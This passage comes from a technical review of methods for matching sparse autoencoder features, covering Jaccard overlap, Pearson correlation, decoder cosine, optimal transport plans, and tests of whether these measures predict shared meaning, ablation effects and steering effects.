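A second ordinary SAE with another random seed is a more useful baseline for judging the design itself. By the same rule, 68 per cent of its features were novel. The figure was 85 per cent for the most restricted Expander SAE, 68 per cent for the one with 50 entries per feature, and 60 per cent for the one with 200. Only the most restricted design therefore seems to have learned a set of features that differs more than a change of seed would produce.

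Nagaraj and colleagues had no such baseline for their best Jaccard matches, which all scored between 0.234 and 0.412. They labelled features above 0.35 "aligned", those from 0.28 to 0.35 "grey matter" and those below 0.25 "alien". Only two Mamba features fell in the grey matter group and only one in the alien group. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that these categories only divide up the observed range, and that the larger Pythia dictionary, with 32,768 features, may inflate the scores.

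Nearest-neighbour matching can also make unrelated features count as aligned. If a single Pythia feature fired on every token, its Jaccard overlap with any Mamba feature would equal the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature fires. A Mamba feature that fired on 36 per cent of tokens would then count as aligned, whatever it responded to. The "alien" feature, which fires strongly on slashes in web addresses, might simply be the one that fires least often.

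This would be easy to check by counting how many different Pythia features appear among the best matches. If a few very frequent features account for most of them, the alignment is an artefact. A full null test would pair each Mamba feature's activations with Pythia activations from different documents and repeat the search. Until someone runs these tests, the 99.98 per cent figure is not evidence that the two models learn the same features. Wang and colleagues' Pearson comparison of Mamba and Pythia is better evidence.

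### Dividing features between dictionaries with a transport plan

All the matching rules so far make a yes-or-no decision about each pair, which suits duplicates better than features that have split or absorbed others. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. It lets one feature correspond partly to several others:

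1. Run both SAEs on the same documents. Divide each feature's energy by its dictionary's total to get a weight $a_j$ for each feature in the first dictionary and $b_k$ for each in the second.
2. Choose a similarity $s_{jk}$, such as decoder cosine or uncentred correlation, and turn it into a cost $c_{jk} = 2(1 - s_{jk})$. Identical features have a cost of 0.
3. Divide each feature's weight among the features of the other dictionary. The amount $P_{jk}$ goes from feature $j$ to feature $k$. The amounts leaving feature $j$ must add up to $a_j$, and those arriving at feature $k$ must add up to $b_k$.
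4. Choose the plan with the lowest total cost, $\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk}$, plus a penalty that favours spreading the weight. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of this penalty.
5. Read off the results. The total cost measures how different the dictionaries are, and $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the share of feature $j$ that corresponds to feature $k$.
6. Resample whole documents many times, and recompute the weights, costs and plan each time to get confidence intervals.

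Absorption shows why dividing the weight is useful. Take the earlier example of a specific concept that occurs on a quarter of a general concept's tokens, with equal strength. One SAE has a separate feature for each concept, and in the other, absorption is complete. With uncentred correlation as the similarity and no spreading penalty, the best plan is:

| | General feature, second SAE | Absorbing feature, second SAE | Total weight |
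|---|---|---|---|
| General feature, first SAE | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Specific feature, first SAE | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total weight | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

A quarter of the general feature's weight goes to the absorbing feature, exactly matching the share of energy that the second SAE's general feature has lost. One-to-one matching would miss this transfer because it would pair the two general features with each other and the two remaining features with each other. In a full dictionary, other features also take some of this weight, so the shares match less exactly.

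Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories. Two features from different seeds both fired mainly on words such as "mom" and "dad". On family stories, 99 per cent of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55 per cent of the second feature's weight. The first feature therefore lies almost entirely within the second, which also covers something else.

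They then compared five SAEs on stories about animals and about families. The average cost between two SAEs was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for families, a difference of 0.026 (95 per cent interval 0.023 to 0.029). About 64 per cent of this difference came from changes in how much each feature was used, and the rest from changes in how similar the features' activations were. When all features were weighted equally instead of by energy, the difference fell to 0.001, and its interval included zero.

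The result held for all 190 pairs among 20 trained SAEs, but it did not extend to larger models. With ten seeds each for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a larger model trained on children's stories, all three intervals included zero. The document intervals also treat the trained SAEs as fixed, so they leave out variation between seeds. In the five-SAE comparison, the standard error from the choice of seeds was about twice that from the choice of documents.

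The spreading penalty makes the raw costs hard to interpret. At $\varepsilon = 0.30$, the setting for the main comparison, the penalty spread each feature's weight over the equivalent of 24 of the 64 possible counterparts, and the cost between an SAE and itself was about 0.38. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, it spread the weight over about six counterparts, and when an SAE was compared with itself, almost all of a feature's weight went to that same feature. A researcher interested in individual features should use a low $\varepsilon$ and report the self-comparison cost next to the cost between dictionaries.

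A transport plan also requires choosing a measure, because its costs are computed from one. The plan must assign all of a feature's weight, so even a feature with no real counterpart gets partners. Suvorikova and colleagues address this by also defining the share of weight that goes to partners that are similar enough, which brings back a score cut-off.

Rarely used features accounted for much of the disagreement even when features were weighted by energy. In SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 features, the weakest features, which together held 10 per cent of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the disagreement. The strongest features, which held half of the energy, accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent. This fits the results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which used decoder cosine and found that unstable features fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average and stable ones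 on 0.44 per cent. A count that treats all features equally therefore makes two dictionaries look more different than they are on the features they use most.

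## Which measure best predicts shared meaning or causal effect?

No published study seems to have tested Jaccard overlap, Pearson correlation and decoder cosine together against shared meaning or causal effect. Decoder cosine has the best evidence for predicting shared meaning, with which it correlates moderately across many SAEs. For causal effects, the best measure depends on the intervention. Ablating a feature changes the output only where the feature is active, so predicting whether two ablations have similar effects requires activation data. Steering adds a feature's decoder direction to the activation vector whether or not the feature is active, so its effect depends on that direction.

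### An early side-by-side test

In 2024, Balcells and colleagues compared several activation measures on GPT-2 Small, using SAEs with 24,576 features for each layer and 10 million tokens of text. They computed Pearson, Jaccard, necessity and sufficiency for all of the roughly 6.6 billion pairs of features in neighbouring layers, using their 20 per cent activation threshold for the last three.

They then used ablation to test whether a high score meant that the upstream feature affected the downstream one:

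1. For each measure, divide the scores into ten equal ranges. From each range, draw ten feature pairs for each of the 11 pairs of neighbouring layers.
2. Run a batch of text through the model. Record the downstream feature's activations and the upstream SAE's reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation vector that the SAE misses.
3. Run the same text again. At the upstream layer, set the upstream feature's activation to zero and rebuild the activation vector from the remaining features.
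4. Add the recorded error back, so that the missing feature is the only change.
5. Let the model continue, and record the downstream feature's activations again.
6. Take the absolute value of the average change.

The average effect rose with all four measures, but least clearly with Jaccard. Balcells and colleagues call the measures at least weak indicators of causal effect.

Jaccard's low rank is not very reliable, because each measure had its own sample of pairs and equal scores on different measures don't mean the same thing. For two features that fire equally often, a Jaccard overlap of 0.5 corresponds to a phi of about 0.67. The effects were also measured in the downstream feature's own units, so features with large activations could dominate the averages.

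Ablation can also miss a real cause. If either of two upstream features is enough to activate a downstream feature fully, ablating one changes nothing because the other still activates it. Each upstream feature would then have a sufficiency close to 1 but an ablation effect close to 0. Ablating both at once would reveal the link, but the test removed only one feature at a time.

Ablating an upstream feature may have a large effect on a downstream feature just because the two represent the same direction in neighbouring layers. The ablation directly removes part of the running activation vector that the downstream encoder reads.

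Decoder cosine should be good at detecting such cases, but Balcells and colleagues set it aside after unpromising early results, for which they give no figures. They didn't include it in the ablation test, so their study doesn't show that it predicts effects any worse. Some of their other results favour it. When they grouped features by activation measures alone, same-layer features in the groups they illustrate had decoder cosines of at least 0.75.

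### Judging scores by their descriptions

Balcells and colleagues ran a binary search for the Pearson correlation at which two features have the same meaning. Starting from a cut-off of 0.5, an experimenter read GPT-3.5's descriptions of the features in random pairs with scores near the cut-off and judged whether their meanings were equivalent. The cut-off moved down if they were and up if they weren't. The search ended at about 0.95. One chain of features that passed this cut-off was about panic and fear and ran from layer 0 to layer 6.

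This cut-off is much stricter than the 0.7 that Peng and colleagues used, partly because it is for equivalent meanings, not related ones. It may also be too strict, because some of the descriptions were wrong. GPT-3.5 described one feature as "words related to padding or cushioning", but the feature fired on the words "pad" and "pads". Its correlation with a feature in the next layer was 0.99, although the two descriptions had little in common. In many such mismatches, the features responded to the same text and one description was inaccurate. These errors make equivalent features look different, which raises the cut-off. A binary search is especially vulnerable to them because one early mistake excludes half of the remaining range.

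Balcells and colleagues also list randomly drawn pairs of features at various scores, and in these lists Jaccard seems to predict shared meaning better than Pearson. Most of the listed pairs with a Jaccard overlap between 0.4 and 0.8 have similar descriptions, such as two features for seriousness and urgency at 0.49. Pairs with similar Pearson scores often have dissimilar descriptions, such as a feature for technical jargon and one for musical instruments and genres, which had a correlation of 0.76. This evidence is weak because there are only about 20 pairs per measure and the descriptions are unreliable, but it disagrees with the ablation ranking.

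For broad and narrow meanings, necessity and sufficiency gave clearer results than either. Balcells and colleagues looked for downstream features with exactly two high-scoring upstream neighbours and compared the three descriptions:

| Measure | Upstream features | Downstream feature |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Animals, especially sheep; the word "Lamb" | Lamb |
| Sufficiency | Organisations with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | The term "Life" |
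| Jaccard | Political parties, especially the Republican Party; events, possibly with the word "party" | The Communist Party |
| Pearson | Contractions; completion or fulfilment | Inviting and sharing information in a formal context |

The necessity example resembles an AND gate, and the sufficiency example resembles an OR gate. The researchers judged these relations by eye, without a score. High necessity shows only that the downstream feature rarely fires unless both upstream features do. An AND gate would also fire whenever both upstream features do. Testing for this requires counting how often the downstream feature fires on tokens where both upstream features fire.

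### Newer tests against meaning

Zhang and Wang ran the largest test of whether decoder cosine predicts shared meaning, using 95,206 feature pairs from 136 SAEs. A language model described each feature from the passages on which it was most active, and a text-embedding model turned each description into a vector. They measured how similar two descriptions were by the cosine between their vectors.

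The rank correlation between decoder cosine and description similarity was moderate, at 0.42, and was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs. Decoder cosine accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the ranking of description similarity, and some of the rest must be noise in the descriptions. Zhang and Wang did not repeat the test with Jaccard or Pearson, although they measured firing overlap for many of the same pairs. Doing so would be the most direct way to find out which measure best predicts description similarity.

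Zhang and Wang found that, among pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, an average of 30 per cent per SAE fired on nearly the same tokens, while 22 per cent fired on almost entirely different ones. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, judge whether the pairs with little overlap were related in meaning. They gave the model examples of both features but not their cosine, and had it judge each pair twice, reversing the order of the features the second time.

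Both judgements identified the features as distinct members of a common category in 13 per cent of the high-cosine pairs and 3 per cent of comparable low-cosine pairs. More than half of the pairs in each group had too little evidence to judge. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 30 pairs, which would mean four pairs against one.

One of the related pairs was a feature for "they" and a feature for "he" and "she". Their decoder cosine was 0.76, but their Jaccard overlap was 0. Jaccard and Pearson would both miss this relation. The near-random cosines between features for antonyms suggest that decoder cosine also misses some relations.

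*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) also found that features with similar decoder directions can have quite different descriptions. It compared the nearest neighbours of six features by decoder cosine and by description. The neighbours by description were almost all about the same topic, while those by decoder cosine were not always obviously related. The decoder-cosine neighbours did have similar nonlocality, a measure of how widely the influences on a feature are spread over the text. A decoder direction may therefore reflect properties that a short topic description leaves out.

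Another approach compares the contexts in which features are active. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* represents each feature by the model's activation vectors on the feature's strongest tokens. Two features are close if their sets of vectors are close, even if the vectors come from different tokens. The paper reports that this method matches features between layers more accurately than methods that use decoder directions or a language model's judgement.

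Some tests of these measures are partly circular. Grandien and colleagues linked image features into hierarchies using their variant of necessity, then repeated this with a correlation computed only where one of the features fires. The necessity-based hierarchies scored better on how reliably a parent fires with its child. Necessity measures almost the same thing, so the better score doesn't show that the links are more meaningful.

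Comparisons with human judgement are even rarer. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) computed the Jaccard overlap between the sets of features active on different words, and found that it correlated only weakly with people's ratings of how typical things are of a category. This is only indirect evidence about Jaccard overlap between features, which is computed from the tokens each feature is active on.

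### Causal similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues proposed a direct measure of whether two features have the same effect. Let $F$ be the part of the model that turns the activation vector $x$ into an output, such as the scores for every possible next token. Ablating feature $j$ changes the output by

$$e_j = F(x - f_j(x)\,d_j) - F(x)$$

The causal similarity of features $j$ and $k$ compares these changes over all tokens:

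$$s_{jk} = \frac{E[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{E\lVert e_j\rVert^2 \; E\lVert e_k\rVert^2}}$$

It is 1 if the two ablations always change the output in the same direction and in proportion to each other. It is 0 if the features never fire together, because on every token at least one of the changes is then zero.

The formula becomes simpler if $F$ is linear. The model then multiplies each feature's contribution by a fixed matrix $J$, and ablating feature $j$ changes the output by $-f_j(x)\,Jd_j$. Causal similarity is then a product of two familiar quantities:

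$$s_{jk} = u_{jk} \cdot \frac{Jd_j \cdot Jd_k}{\lVert Jd_j\rVert\,\lVert Jd_k\rVert}$$

Here $u_{jk}$ is the uncentred correlation of the activations, and the fraction is the cosine between the two decoder directions after the later layers have transformed them. This cosine lies between −1 and 1, so causal similarity can't exceed the uncentred correlation in magnitude.

For example, suppose that features A and B from the sample of 1,000 tokens have the decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and that C and D have the same two directions. If the later layers double the second coordinate, the cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.35, as in the earlier example of a stretched layer. The causal similarities are then

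$$s_{AB} = 0.99 \times 0.35 = 0.35, \qquad s_{CD} = 0.20 \times 0.35 = 0.07$$

C and D could not exceed 0.20 even with identical decoder directions, although their Jaccard overlap is 1 when any nonzero activation counts as firing.

A low uncentred correlation therefore rules out similar ablation effects in a linear model, but a high one does not guarantee them, even when the decoder cosine is also high. Suppose A and B have decoder directions proportional to $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, which have a cosine of 0.98. If the later layers ignore the first coordinate, only the second coordinates, which have opposite signs, affect the output. The causal similarity is then −0.99, even though the Pearson correlation and the decoder cosine are both close to 1.

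Real models are not linear, and their output can be much more sensitive on some tokens than on others. Suppose two features each fire on ten tokens with equal strength and share two of them, so that their uncentred correlation is 0.2. If both ablations change the output in the same direction, and their effects are five times as large on the shared tokens, the causal similarity is

$$\frac{2 \times 25}{2 \times 25 + 8} \approx 0.86$$

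The limit set by the uncentred correlation no longer holds. Suvorikova and colleagues give a corrected limit that weights each token by the model's sensitivity at that token, but calculating it requires information about the later layers.

The linear approximation can also fail on a single token if the ablated contribution is large. In the paper's example, $F(z) = z + Kz^3$ and ablation moves $z$ from 0 to −1. The slope at 0 predicts a change of −1, but the actual change is $-1-K$, or −11 if $K$ is 10. The error bound grows with the square of the activation, so the approximation is least certain where a feature is strongest. The paper's main experiments compare activations, not causal effects, so it seems to be an open question how well the product formula works for trained SAEs.

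### Decoder cosine and ablation effects

Droste and colleagues ran the largest test comparing decoder cosine with the effects of ablation. Each candidate in their Pythia-160M test combined a layer 7 feature, an update feature from inside layer 8 and a target feature after layer 8. They ablated the update feature where it and the layer 7 feature were both active, and counted an effect as strong if the target feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

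Of the 262,735 candidates, 14.5 per cent had a strong effect. The share rose to 70 per cent among those with a cosine of at least 0.7 between the update and target features, so a high cosine is good evidence of a direct effect. But only 6 per cent of all strong effects came from these candidates. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4, and accepting a high cosine between the target and either of the other two features, would still miss 62 per cent of the strong effects.

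Decoder cosine did better in Gemma-3-4B, where the researchers tested only their 30,000 highest-ranked candidates. Selecting the same number by the cosine between the update and target features would have recovered 68 per cent of the strong effects, compared with 14 per cent for the cosine between the earlier layer's feature and the target.

Both experiments chose their candidates by activation patterns, so they don't show how decoder cosine would perform alone. The definition of a strong effect may also be lenient for rare features. If a feature fires on one token in 1,000, always at the same strength, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 3 per cent of that strength. A change of only 6 per cent of its activation would then count as strong.

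### Steering effects

Two features that never fire together have a causal similarity of 0, but steering with either could still change the output in the same way. In a linear model, the similarity between two steering effects is the cosine between the transformed decoder directions, so it does not depend on activation correlation.

Zhang and Wang give an example of two features from an SAE for Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but both fired on only 7 of the 366 tokens where at least one did. Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction at the end of 18 unfinished phrases, such as "Her stated", where neither feature was active. This raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word by an average of 0.56 for one feature and 0.61 for the other. The average increase was 0.47 larger than for control features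 with unrelated directions.

Across the 18 phrases, the two features' effects had a cosine of 0.94. Some of this agreement arises because both features raised the score on most phrases, which would give a cosine of roughly 0.5 even if their effects were otherwise unrelated. The test also covers only one word, which Zhang and Wang chose after exploratory work, so the features may affect other words differently.

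*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) has a similar result for features in different layers, again from a single case. It starts from a feature at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B with a strong steering effect, and finds the features in other layers with the most similar decoder directions. Both the cosines and the steering effects tended to shrink with distance from layer 28. Adding the original feature's direction at earlier layers still had a comparably strong effect, which suggests that the similar features work by adding nearly the same direction.

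In a larger study, *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to add a feature's direction to raise the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They did not test whether two features have similar steering effects. Features with many close neighbours by decoder cosine tended to need less steering. The rank correlation between a feature's average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours and the required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 at layer 20 of the 2B model. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering one feature also pushes the model along its neighbours' directions, which helps if the neighbours promote refusal too.

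They also tested each feature's average Pearson correlation with the features most often active alongside it, which added little to the prediction. But they computed those correlations from just 99 prompts, on which many of the features never fired, so the result is weak evidence about whether Pearson or decoder cosine better predicts steering.
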